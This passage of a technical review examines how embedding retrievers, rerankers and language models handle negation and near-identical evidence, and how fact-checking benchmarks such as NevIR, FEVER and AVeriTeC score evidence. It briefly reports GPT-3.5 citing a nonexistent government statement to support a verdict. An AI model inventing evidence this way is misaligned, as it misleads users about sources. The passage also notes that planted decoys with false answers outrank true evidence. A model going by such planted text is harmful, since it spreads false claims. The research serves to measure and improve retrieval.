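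The share of fully reversed pairs can be worked out from two other figures. Let $p$ be the share of pairs with both queries right and $r$ the share with both wrong. Every other pair has one query right out of two, so the share of single queries that the model gets right is

$$a=p+\frac{1-p-r}{2}=\frac{1+p-r}{2}$$

and therefore $r=1+p-2a$. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, give both figures for a hybrid search that puts 70% of its weight on an embedding model from the current Qwen3 series and the rest on two word-based scores. It got 52.3% of queries right but only 10.8% of pairs. That implies it reversed about 6% of pairs, and for about 83% it ranked the same passage first whichever way the query went.

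Weller and colleagues also found that reversals were uncommon among the 2023 models. The highest rate was about 20%, for a bi-encoder called RocketQA.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

None of the nine bi-encoders tested in 2023 got more than 12% of pairs right, and their vectors for the two passages in a pair were nearly identical. ColBERT, which stores a vector for each word or part of a word and adds up the scores of the best match for each part of the query, reached 19.7%. But in every example that Weller and colleagues inspected, the negation word was never the best match for any part of the query. Only some of the cross-encoders did better than random guessing.

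van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, got nearly the same scores for the old models and added newer ones. The table also includes the 2026 results from Bian and colleagues.

| System | What it compares | Tested | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | – | – | 25% |
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 2023 | 2.0% |
| Nine bi-encoders | One vector per text | 2023 | 6.8–11.1% |
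| MonoT5-3B | Query and passage together | 2023 | 50.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | One vector per text | 2025 | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | One vector per text | 2025 | 39.0% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Query and passage together | 2025 | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Query and both passages together | 2025 | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Query and both passages together | 2025 | 77.3% |
| Hybrid search, mostly Qwen3 embedding | Vectors and shared words | 2026 | 10.8% |
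| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Query and passage together | 2026 | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Query and passage together | 2026 | 59.0% |

Size explains only part of the differences. GritLM uses the same base model as one version of Promptriever, which got 19.7%. Van den Elsen and colleagues suggest that GritLM benefits from its additional training as a text generator. RankLlama, a reranker with 7 billion parameters, got 31.6%, while the Jina reranker got more than twice that score with 278 million. The researchers suspect that the Jina reranker's training data contained more or better examples of negation, but the data isn't public.

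The language models at the top of the 2025 results had an advantage over the bi-encoders because their prompt contained the query and both passages together. But Qwen2-1.5B, also a language model, got only 11.4% in the same format. Five worked examples raised GPT-4o to 76.9% but lowered Mistral-7B from 46.3% to 39.0%. Since o3-mini dates from early 2025, newer models would probably score higher than 77.3%.

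The 2026 figures are not strictly comparable with the others. Bian and colleagues had each system search 2,081 passages and then checked how it ranked the two being compared, whereas the earlier tests gave each model only those two. The change of format seems to have made little difference to the BGE reranker, which scored 43.5% in 2025 and 43.4% in 2026. The 10.8% is the score for the whole hybrid, so the embedding model alone might do somewhat better or worse. No embedding model in these tests scored higher than GritLM's 39.0%.

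In the full search, the right passage ranked 4.0 on average and its near-twin 4.2, and both were in the top ten for 93% of queries. A fact-checking system that keeps ten results will therefore usually retrieve both the passage that supports a claim and the one that denies it, and a later step can then tell them apart. A system that keeps only the top result will do much worse. The right passage came first in the full list for 34% of queries, and for 59% after Qwen3-14B had graded the top 20.

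### How far to trust the answer key

Human performance on NevIR is supposedly 100%, and later papers use that figure to measure how far models fall short. It comes from three people who judged ten pairs and made no mistakes. If people in general got only 74% of pairs right, they would still get all ten right about 5% of the time, since $0.74^{10}\approx0.05$. The human test is therefore too small to show whether o3-mini's 77.3% is well below human performance or close to it.

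Some pairs may not have one right answer. In the nickel pair, the "except" passage implies that countries other than the United States and Canada did replace nickel, so it arguably bears on both queries. Bian and colleagues report a human review of 76 queries from their development set, which found the two passages equally good for 19 and reached no decision on four. Of the other judgments, 47 agreed with the official answer and five disagreed. The sample is small, and they don't offer the review as a replacement for the official answers.

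Qwen3-14B's errors are consistent with this. It graded each passage from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning it explicitly met every condition in the query. For 27% of queries it gave both passages the same grade, usually a 4, and these ties account for 61% of its remaining failures. When the grades differed, the right passage had the higher one 92% of the time. The 27% is close to the review's 25% (19 of 76), though the queries were different and the match could be a coincidence. Van den Elsen and colleagues also found that the best models tended to fail on hard items. In one such item, the invitation was to a formal exhibition in one passage and an informal one in the other, and the query was about whether the event was officially organised.

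So a perfect system might score well under 100%. This matters for judging the language models, but it does little to explain the embedding models' low scores. Even if a quarter of the pairs were too ambiguous to judge, scores of 10.8% or 22.6% would still be very low.

### A test that word matching seems to win

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, built a much larger set, CoverageBench-Negate, with 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. They started from an existing benchmark that lists, for each of 284 topics, the short claims that a complete answer should cover and the documents that support each claim. A language model wrote the opposite of each claim, then found the words in a document that supported the original claim and rewrote them to support the opposite. In one document, for example, it changed a statement that a child's white blood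 cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated".

Abrishamchian and colleagues then compared the scores that each retriever gave to the two versions for the same topic. The cleanest cases are the smallest edits, which change less than 2% of a document's characters. In these pairs, BM25 scored the original higher 84% of the time, compared with 58% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 56% for a current Jina model, where 50% means no preference. They conclude that BM25 distinguishes the nearly identical versions far better than the dense retrievers do.

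BM25 scores the two versions differently, but not because of what they assert. The topics are unchanged from the original benchmark and take no side on the claims. Both versions are equally on topic for someone reading about blood counts after an infection, so a good retriever would not favour the original. The benchmark's stated purpose is to test whether retrievers still find evidence that contradicts what language models learned in training. By that standard, 84% is a poor result, because BM25 ranks the contradicting document below the original in about five out of six pairs.

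Two features of the BM25 formula could produce the 84%. BM25 rewards words that a document shares with the topic. The edit deletes the wording of the original claim, which is likely to include such words, and the new wording may not contain them. Negating a sentence also tends to make it longer, and BM25 gives a longer document a slightly lower score for every word it matches. The paper doesn't separate these effects. NevIR comes close to testing the explanation because its queries exclude every word that only one passage contains. Word matching scored 2% on NevIR.

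The dense retrievers' results are hard to interpret for a different reason. A score near 50% could mean that a model can't tell the versions apart, or that it represents the difference but treats both as equally relevant to a neutral topic. The two versions' scores typically differed by only about 0.01, which favours the first explanation. Settling the question would require queries that match only one version, as in NevIR.

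The pairs are also imperfect. Two people checked a sample of 120, and one accepted 90% of the negations as contradictions while the other accepted 78%. They disagreed more about whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim, with one saying yes for 88% of pairs and the other for 58%. The comparison also covers only pairs in which both versions ranked in a retriever's top 1,000, so the percentages for BM25 and Qwen3 come from different sets of pairs.

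These results don't justify returning to word matching. On the parent benchmark, *CoverageBench* (2026) reports that dense retrieval with Qwen3 beat BM25 on most datasets in both relevance and the range of claims covered. Adding the edited documents and negated claims lowered one measure of coverage in the top 20 by 17% for BM25 and by 22–25% for the dense retrievers. Some drop was inevitable because 20 results now had to cover up to twice as many claims.

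### Missing answers and altered facts

Besides negation, embeddings handle other differences badly. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested whether retrievers rank a document that contains the answer above one that only mentions the subject. Their benchmark, ColDeR, uses articles in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact, so the researchers could build documents sentence by sentence and change one thing at a time.

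When two documents differed only in whether the opening sentence gave the answer, most of the retrievers scored the one with the answer higher. But they also favoured documents that were shorter, put the key sentence first, repeated the subject's name, or spelled it exactly as the query did. Several of these effects were stronger than the effect of including the answer.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined them. One query was about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The decoy repeats the game's name twice and adds a sentence about its mixed reviews. The document with the answer has a sentence naming Ubisoft, with the same four sentences about a Nigerian town before and after it. Across 250 such pairs, the eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases.

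These documents are extreme. Few real ones put a fact between two copies of unrelated text, and cutting documents into short passages, as many systems do, would remove most of the padding. However, anyone who wants to plant a false claim can write a decoy. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a sentence with a wrong answer to the decoys, the retrievers ranked the decoys above the true evidence every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of questions correctly when it had the document with the evidence. When it had the decoy instead, it performed 34% worse than with no document at all.

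*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) turned table rows into sentences and tested how well embeddings retrieved the right row. Sentences that listed every column worked better than sentences with just enough columns to identify the row, and shuffling the columns made little difference. The advantage of longer sentences seems to contradict the preference for short texts, but the two findings are compatible if extra text raises the score when it is about the query's subject and lowers it when it is about something else. In both cases, the score depends little on whether the text is sufficient to answer the query.

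In *SURE or Not?*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar results on a broader benchmark. They tested ten dense retrievers with between 110 million and 8 billion parameters. The models had trouble detecting small differences in meaning and recognising the same meaning in different words. Larger models weren't reliably better, but more varied training data generally helped on the harder tasks.

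Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, tested whether retrievers can distinguish true details from false ones. Each question has a true opening, such as a description of the title "Telegraph Act", and four possible continuations. One is true, and the others each contain a single error, such as "Wireless Bill" for "Telegraph Bill". The retrievers picked the continuation whose vector was closest to that of the opening and were typically right 25–35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The language models these retrievers were adapted from picked the continuation to which they assigned the highest probability and were typically right 60–70% of the time.

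Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval training makes a model lose factual knowledge. That may be true, but the comparison favours the language models, which had trained on exactly this task, predicting how a text continues. The opening also doesn't contain the missing fact, so the retriever would have to have learned it in training. In ordinary use, a retriever only has to find a text that states the fact.

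Two follow-up tests are more informative about search. In one, Wu and colleagues added 996 continuations from other questions. The best retriever's accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%, which they describe as acute sensitivity to the number of distractors. But accuracy from guessing would fall much further, from 25% to 0.1%. If the retriever's accuracy among the original four stayed the same, it picked one of those four about 80% of the time, so it was good at finding the right subject but little better than chance at choosing the true statement about it.

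In the other test, GPT-4.1 reworded the true continuations to be as unlike the opening as possible without changing their meaning. A retriever and a reranker then got right only about 30% of the questions they had answered correctly before. So reading both texts together, which helps so much with negation, didn't stop the reranker from favouring false statements worded more like the opening.

### Retraining and its cost to ordinary search

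The obvious fix is to train on minimal pairs, and NevIR includes 948 for this purpose. In experiments by van den Elsen and colleagues, this training raised one bi-encoder's score from 11.1% to 50.1% and the score of the reranker MonoT5-base from 34.9% to 71.3%.

Ordinary search got much worse after training. The usual test is MS MARCO, a large collection of real queries, and the measure is mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the first right answer is at the top, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on. The bi-encoder averaged 0.06, which means that right answers mostly no longer appeared near the top. It matched exact names poorly, and for a query about one person it returned documents about other famous people. Stopping training when the average across both tests was highest gave 0.20 on MS MARCO and 48.9% on NevIR. For MonoT5-base, the same rule raised the search score from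 0.16 to 0.30 without lowering its NevIR score.

It is also unclear how much the models learned about negation in general. Van den Elsen and colleagues tested the retrained models on ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Training on NevIR didn't help the bi-encoder, ColBERT or Mistral-7B on ExcluIR, and training on ExcluIR didn't help them on NevIR. Only MonoT5-base improved in both directions. They attribute this to its size and to the way it reads the query and document together, but size can't be the reason, since Mistral-7B is about 30 times larger. Training on both sets together worked well for all the models, which suggests they needed examples of each kind.

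Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*. They distinguish negation by words such as "not", by exclusion ("besides"), by prefixes and suffixes ("unlocked"), by verbs with a negative meaning ("refuse"), and by opposites such as "fast" and "slow". When they classified the existing benchmarks automatically, about 82% of ExcluIR was exclusion. NevIR's validation set was mostly "not", prefixes and suffixes, and negative verbs, with hardly any exclusion. Training on one benchmark therefore gives a model few examples of the kinds of negation that the other tests.

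They used GPT-4o-mini to generate a set of pairs covering all the types, and retrained the same bi-encoder on it. The table compares this with training on NevIR and on a mixture of about the same size.

| Training data | NevIR pairs right after 1 pass | After 20 passes | MS MARCO score after 1 pass | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 12% | 52% | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Generated pairs | 34% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
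| Mixture | 36% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.01 |

The generated pairs greatly speed up learning. After one pass they give most of the benefit with little harm to ordinary search, so they are more useful than their final scores indicate. With longer training, they harm ordinary search even more than NevIR alone does. Human annotators got only about 66% of a sample of the pairs right, so either the task is harder than it looks or many of the pairs are faulty.

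*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) argues for using affixes in particular in extra pre-training. However, it also fine-tunes its smaller models on NevIR's own training pairs before testing them on NevIR, so we can't tell from those scores whether the extra pre-training would be enough by itself.

The damage extends beyond one model or dataset. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* reports tests on four bi-encoders trained with negated sentences and sentences with swapped roles ("the man bit the dog") as wrong answers. Performance on ordinary search fell by 8–9% for small models and by up to 40% for medium ones, and the vectors of the contrasting sentences moved only partly apart. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, call a similar conflict between fine detail and overall meaning the "granularity dilemma".

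One cause of the damage may be that a model trained only on pairs learns nothing about the rest of the collection. Bian and colleagues trained a small ranking model only on which passage in each pair was better. It ordered more pairs correctly than the hybrid search did, but the right passage's average rank worsened from 4 to 92. Adding eight random passages to each training example, to be ranked below both passages in the pair, brought the average back to 3.6, but about half of the gain on the pairs disappeared.

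### Corrections that leave the model alone

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, changes how embedding vectors are compared instead of retraining the models. The paper starts with two sentences that people rate as almost equivalent, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine embedding models put the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally.

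The models did worse on this example than on average. Across all the close paraphrases in the dataset, they placed the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than they placed the negation 77% of the time. The negation was closer about half the time when compared with sentences that people rate as roughly equivalent but with some important difference, and 99% of the time when compared with sentences on other subjects. The models thus treat a negation as a fairly serious change of detail, but fact-checking requires a much larger separation between a sentence and its negation.

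Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension of the vectors. For every dimension $k$, Cao calculates how much it adds to a text's similarity to its paraphrase, subtracts how much it adds to the similarity to its negation, and averages the difference over some training examples. After rescaling, this average is $\bar v^k$, and the dimension gets the weight

$$w^k=\frac{e^{a\bar v^k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v^i}}$$

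where a larger $a$ puts more emphasis on the dimensions that respond to negation. The weights raised the share of correct choices between paraphrase and negation from 77.3% to 81.9%. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell by only about one percentage point.

As with retraining, the result depends on the kind of negation in the training examples. Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, which combines negations with opposites, so that a model has to recognise "not open" as a paraphrase of "closed". Without the weights, the models chose correctly from three options about 59% of the time. Weights learned from the simple negations added 2.4 points, while weights learned from just 200 of the harder examples added about 15. A system can easily limit the damage by using the weights when negation matters and the plain vectors otherwise. But these tests measure how well a model chooses a paraphrase,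 and Cao doesn't report how the weights affect a search through a large collection.

The correction by Vexler and colleagues, which the previous section introduced, also leaves the encoder unchanged. It added 19 to 25 points on NevIR, where it takes a simple form. For the negated query $q_2$ and its plain counterpart $q_1$, the new score of a document $d$ is

$$S'(q_2,d)=2S(q_2,d)-S(q_1,d)$$

Suppose that one passage answers the plain query and another answers the negated one. The first passage leads by 0.04 for the plain query and still leads by 0.01 for the negated query, where it should rank second. The corrected lead for the negated query is 2 × 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.02, so the right passage now comes first. The method works whenever negating the query shrinks the lead by more than half, so its success shows that many encoders respond to "not", but too weakly to change the order. The method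 also requires the plain and negated queries to have different right answers. NevIR guarantees this, but there is no such guarantee for a claim from a speech or a news article.

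## Whether closer evidence gives better verdicts on fact-checking benchmarks

Minimal pairs test only the search model. A working fact-checker also has a component that reads the search results and can ignore a passage that is similar to the claim but useless as evidence. Fact-checking benchmarks test the whole process, from a claim and a collection of documents to a verdict. Better evidence does improve verdicts on these benchmarks, but verdicts improve much less than retrieval scores do. The results are harder to interpret than they look because, until 2025, the main benchmark for real-world claims scored evidence by its word overlap with a reference answer.

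### Three benchmarks

FEVER, released in 2018, is the largest of these benchmarks. Its 185,455 claims are altered sentences from Wikipedia, and a system has to check them against 5.4 million Wikipedia documents. The labels are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough info". Annotators also marked the sentences that justify each label. *From Relevance to Utility* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 1.86 relevant sentences per claim.

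SciFact applies a similar scheme to science, with about 1,400 claims and 5,183 abstracts of research papers. An abstract can support a claim, refute it or leave it undecided. An extension, SciFact-Open, keeps 279 of the claims and enlarges the collection to 500,000 abstracts. According to *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking*, systems that had done well on SciFact lost at least 15 points in the larger collection, which contains many more abstracts on the right subject that don't settle the claim.

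*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 real claims taken from articles by 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each fact-check into questions and answered them from web pages published before the claim. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim from November 2020 that the United States had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. The answers show that emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", a label that AVeriTeC adds to the usual three. It covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context.

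AVeriTeC's annotators also tested whether the evidence was sufficient. One annotator collected evidence as questions and answers and chose a verdict. Another saw only the claim and that evidence, and chose a verdict independently. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the team discarded any claim whose verdicts still differed.

### Why some correct verdicts earn nothing

FEVER and AVeriTeC count a verdict as correct only if the system also returned adequate evidence. Without this rule, a system could score well by guessing. Journalists mostly check dubious claims, so 72% of the claims in AVeriTeC's 2025 test set are refuted, and a system that always answered "refuted" would be right that often.

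Language models can also reach the right verdict while citing invented evidence. In the original AVeriTeC experiments, Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a claim about the amounts of vitamins K and A in a cup of dandelion greens. The model correctly answered "supported", but it cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist, whereas the annotators' evidence consisted of several figures and a calculation.

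Evidence is easy to check on FEVER because a program can test whether the system returned the annotated Wikipedia sentences. On the open web, many pages state the same fact in different words, and different facts can lead to the same verdict. AVeriTeC therefore needed a way to judge whether a system's evidence was as good as the annotators'.

### The shared tasks of 2024 to 2026

AVeriTeC has been the basis of two competitions, known as shared tasks. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports on the later one. In 2026 a related dataset, AVerImaTeC, extended the format to claims that combine text with images, and *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

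| | AVeriTeC 2024 | AVeriTeC 2025 | AVerImaTeC 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims | 2,214, text | 1,000 newer ones, text | 352, text and images |
| Models | Any | Open-weight, on one GPU, about a minute per claim | Any |
| Test of evidence | Word overlap of at least 0.25 | Share of reference facts covered, at least 0.5 | Same measure extended to images, at least 0.3 |
| Baseline | 11% | 20.23% | 11.36% |
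| Winner | 63% | 33.17% | 54.55% |

Each competition used a different scale, so the apparent collapse and partial recovery in winning scores may not reflect changes in performance. *Exploring Semantic Filtering Heuristics For Efficient Claim Verification* (Upravitelev, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) scores two systems on the 2025 test set using both the 2024 and 2025 tests of evidence. The official baseline gets 0.497 with the 2024 test and 0.202 with the 2025 one, while the paper's own system gets 0.494 and 0.205. The claims and outputs were the same, so changing the test of evidence alone cut both scores by nearly 60%.

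The restriction to small open models may have mattered less. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model in the winning 2025 system with GPT-4o, the score fell from 33.17% to 26.9%, though nobody had tuned the system for GPT-4o. The 2024 entrants also had an accidental advantage, because the document collection included articles by human fact-checkers who had already checked some of the claims.

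The organisers' work on the collection also provides a test of searching by resemblance to the claim. They checked whether Google's results contained complete evidence for 20 claims. Searching for the claim alone succeeded for six, searching with questions written by a language model for nine, and searching with the annotators' questions for 16. The sample is small, and Google does not rank pages by embeddings alone, but the difference between six and 16 is large. A page that settles a claim may share little of its wording, and a good question describes what such a page would contain.

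Yet the winner in 2025 used the claim itself as its query and ranked the documents with an ordinary embedding model. It could do so because the organisers had used the annotators' questions and answers to build the collection, and had added the annotators' own sources. Each claim came with about 600 readable pages. Similarity search works much better in a collection like this than it would on the open web, because the annotators have already asked the right questions.

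### Training a retriever on what helps the verifier

Zhang and colleagues argue that a retriever should look for sentences that are useful to the verifier, the component that chooses the verdict. Their retriever, FER, starts with an ordinary ranking model that picks 25 candidate sentences. A further model reads the claim and all the candidates together and selects from them. Part of its training loss penalises it for departing from the annotators' choice of sentences. The other part comes from a verifier trained beforehand:

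$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uti}}=P(y^*\mid c,E^*)-P(y^*\mid c,R)$$

Here $c$ is the claim, $y^*$ is the correct label, $E^*$ is the annotated evidence, and $R$ is the set of sentences the retriever selected. If the verifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with the annotated evidence and 0.6 with the retrieved sentences, the loss is 0.3. Retrieving a sentence that resembles the claim but adds no information the verifier can use does not change the loss.

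The usual measure of retrieval on FEVER is F1, which combines precision (the share of returned sentences that are annotated evidence) with recall (the share of annotated evidence that the system returned). FER scored 78.84 on the test set, against 63.74 for the best earlier system. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 23.7%, which is relative to the earlier score. On the development set, FER scored 84.31, a relative gain of 10% over a stronger system that scored 76.72.

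The verifier's feedback added less than three points of the 15-point improvement, since the same retriever reached 76.08 on the test set without it. Much of the rest probably came from returning fewer sentences. In several older systems, only about a quarter of the returned sentences were annotated evidence, compared with 79% for FER.

Verdicts changed even less. Zhang and colleagues replaced the evidence used by five existing verifiers with FER's sentences. The FEVER score, which counts correct verdicts with correct evidence, rose by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. KGAT, the strongest of the five, gained the least, even though FER tripled the share of real evidence in KGAT's input from 25%. A good verifier can evidently cope with extra sentences. FER also found only 78% of the annotated evidence, compared with 87% for KGAT's own search, which may have cancelled some of the benefit.

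*The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* tests a simpler version of the idea, in which the verifier helps to rerank documents and no retriever needs retraining. A reranker gives each abstract a relevance score between 0 and 1. A verifier trained on SciFact then estimates the probability that the abstract supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The new score is

$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{rel}}+p_{\text{support}}+p_{\text{refute}}\right)$$

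Suppose an abstract has a relevance of 0.9, but the verifier assigns a 90% probability that it neither supports nor refutes the claim. Its score is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. An abstract with a relevance of 0.6 and a 90% probability of supporting or refuting the claim ranks higher, with a score of (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75. Refuting evidence raises the score as much as supporting evidence does.

On SciFact-Open, the share of labelled evidence in the top five results rose from 57.2% to 62.6%, but the share in the top ten barely changed, from 71.1% to 71.3%. On Check-COVID, a set of claims from news about COVID-19, the top-five share rose from 82.1% to 84.0%. For the SciFact-Open claim that women with the APOE4 gene variant have a reduced risk of Alzheimer's disease, the reranker had ranked one of the five relevant abstracts 302nd. The verifier's feedback raised it to 27th, but a system that reads ten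 abstracts would still miss it.

The experiment measured only retrieval, so it does not show whether the verdicts would improve. Using the same verifier to judge the claim also risks circularity, because the formula ranks abstracts higher when the verifier classifies them with high confidence, including those it classifies wrongly.

### Judging evidence by shared words

AVeriTeC's original scoring method had the weakness that the benchmark might have exposed in its competitors. It treated a text that resembled good evidence as good evidence. The method, Hungarian METEOR, compares the annotators' question-answer pairs $y_1,\dots,y_n$ with the system's:

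$$u=\frac{1}{n}\max_{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f\big(m(y_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The function $f$ is METEOR, a word-matching measure designed for machine translation. The matching $m$ assigns each of the annotators' pairs a different item from the system's evidence, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the highest total score. A pair without a match scores 0. If the annotators wrote two pairs and the system's best matches score 0.4 and 0.2, then $u$ is 0.3 and the evidence passes the cutoff of 0.25. If the system submits only the better match, $u$ drops to 0.2 and its verdict gets no credit.

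People would have trouble passing this test. When a second group of annotators independently collected evidence for 100 of the claims, their question-answer pairs averaged 0.22 when scored against the first group's, which is below the cutoff. To establish how much South Africans drink, one annotator used the country's rank in Africa and another used the average litres per person. Either could be valid, but the texts share few words.

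Systems could gain points without finding any new evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues raised the baseline's 2024 score by half a point just by submitting each question three times. In one high-scoring example from the shared-task reports, the claim was that Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to leave cyclists five feet of space when overtaking. The system submitted two questions that repeated the claim's terms, and the answer to both was "No answer could be found."

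Another high-scoring example concerns a claim that a new teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. The system's evidence repeated those figures, but the annotators had found £21,588 and £23,720. The evidence scored high because its wording matched the annotators' evidence, even though the numbers differed. A human rater made the same mistake, giving it full marks for covering the reference.

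Over 278 human-rated samples from 2024, Hungarian METEOR scores had a correlation of 0.005 with ratings for coverage of the reference and 0.008 with ratings for relevance to the claim, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 means no relationship. The evidence score was therefore almost useless for judging quality on a single claim. The ranking of whole systems was more reliable and broadly agreed with the human ratings, perhaps because errors on individual claims partly cancel out over a large test set and the final score also depends on the verdicts.

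### Ev2R and its own weak points

The replacement comes from Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*. A language model splits the system's evidence and the reference evidence into short factual statements and checks each statement against the other text. Recall is the share of reference statements that the system's evidence supports, and precision is the share of the system's statements that the reference supports. The full score combines their F1 with the output of a trained verdict model:

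$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}F_1+\tfrac{1}{2}P(y^*\mid c,\hat{E})$$

The last term is the probability that the verdict model gives to the correct label $y^*$ after reading the claim $c$ and the system's evidence $\hat{E}$. The formula therefore rewards evidence both for agreeing with the reference and for leading the model to the correct verdict.

VitaminC is a demanding test of such a score because it contains nearly identical passages that support and refute the same claims. Akhtar and colleagues measured how well each metric predicts whether two pieces of evidence lead to the same verdict. Hungarian METEOR's correlation with the right answer was 0.001 on VitaminC and −0.03 on AVeriTeC. Ev2R, with GPT-4o as its language model, did much better, at 0.28 and 0.50, but it still makes many errors on individual claims.

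The shared tasks use only the recall part of Ev2R. In 2025, its correlation with human ratings was 0.40 for coverage and 0.24 for relevance. This stricter metric may also have caught wrong figures that the old word-overlap metric missed. In 2024, under the old metric, systems averaged 0.29 on both numerical claims and claims about events. In 2025, they averaged 0.16 on numerical claims and 0.30 on event claims, and the organisers think the new metric probably contributed to the gap.

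Ev2R still depends on the reference evidence. One claim was that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by emigrants. The annotators' evidence put it seventh and a system's evidence put it sixth. Either figure refutes the claim, but the comparison of facts gave the system a low score because the figures differed. Using recall alone also means that a system loses nothing by adding irrelevant passages, or passages that contradict the rest of its evidence, as long as it stays within the limit of ten.

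Ev2R also remains somewhat sensitive to wording. Replacing words with synonyms lowered its recall by 11%, slightly more than it lowered METEOR's score. Across all the harmless edits in that test, though, Ev2R's recall fell by an average of 3%, compared with 10% for METEOR.

The trained verdict model in the full score would have compensated for some of these faults, as it would in the Nigerian case. But it began as an NLI model, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that such models often rely on overlapping words. NLI models also perform poorly on long documents. In 2024 the organisers used one to check whether the teams' sources supported their answers, and it labelled about 80% of the pairs neutral. People then examined 20 answers from each of the top four teams, all labelled neutral or contradictory by the model, and found that the sources supported between 12 and 20 of each team's answers.

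The measure is weaker for image claims. In 2026, Cao and colleagues found that its scores had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of coverage. Two people's ratings of the same evidence had a correlation of only 0.50, so part of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

### Good evidence that nobody labelled

A benchmark normally treats a document without a label as wrong. Suppose two abstracts refute a claim equally well, but the annotators found only one. A similarity search ranks the labelled abstract first, and a reranker that can recognise evidence ranks the unlabelled one first. Recall in the top result is 100% for the search and zero for the reranker, though both results are equally useful to a reader. Even if the unlabelled abstract were better evidence, the benchmark would still score the reranker lower.

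These gaps can favour systems that search by similarity. AVeriTeC's annotators used a Google search bar when the sources linked from the fact-checking article were not enough. Such a search is less likely to return evidence that shares few terms with the claim or the annotator's question, so that evidence is less likely to be labelled. A reranker should have its main advantage on this kind of evidence.

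Human ratings from the 2025 shared task suggest that the problem is common. Raters marked 79% of the evidence samples as mostly or very relevant to the claim, but judged that 41% covered little or none of the reference evidence. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the samples were relevant to the claim but had little or nothing in common with the reference evidence. Some of these samples may not have been enough to reach a verdict, but a score based on the reference can't distinguish them from samples that justified the verdict with different evidence.

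The gains from verifier feedback are uncertain for the same reason. An unlabelled abstract that the verifier promoted on SciFact-Open may be irrelevant, or it may be real evidence that was never labelled, but it counts as a mistake in the recall figures either way. The true benefit could therefore be larger than the five points measured in the top-five results.

### What plain similarity can do

DeReC is the best case for ordinary dense retrieval. In *When retrieval outperforms generation*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2025) tested it on two datasets of claims with news reports attached. RAWFC has 2,012 claims and three labels, and LIAR-RAW has 12,590 claims and six labels. DeReC embeds the sentences of the reports, takes the ten with the highest cosine similarity to the claim, and passes them with the claim to a classifier trained separately for each dataset.

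On RAWFC, DeReC's verdicts had an F1 of 64.6, compared with 61.2 for L-Defense, in which a language model writes explanations for both sides before another model chooses a verdict. (The abstract gives DeReC's F1 as 65.58, but the results list that figure as its precision.) On LIAR-RAW, DeReC's F1 was 33.1, compared with 32.5 for the best competing system. The faster version of DeReC processed RAWFC in 24 minutes, while L-Defense took seven and a half hours.

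The result shows that cosine similarity can be enough for choosing a classifier's input. DeReC never uses it to decide whether a sentence supports the claim. The ten selected sentences can include both supporting and refuting ones, and the classifier processes them together with the claim. The exact quality of the search seems to matter little on RAWFC, where an embedding model with 137 million parameters gave the same F1 as one with 1.5 billion. The systems DeReC was compared with used ChatGPT and Llama 2, so it might not beat a current language model.

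Upravitelev and colleagues used cosine scores to decide some of the verdicts in their 2025 AVeriTeC entry. Their system retrieves ten groups of sentences. If even the closest group has a cosine similarity below 0.82, it answers "not enough evidence". If the variance of the ten scores is above 0.0007, it answers "conflicting evidence", on the theory that supporting and refuting passages should differ in their similarity to the query. A language model reads the evidence only when neither rule applies, and it then chooses between "supported" and "refuted".

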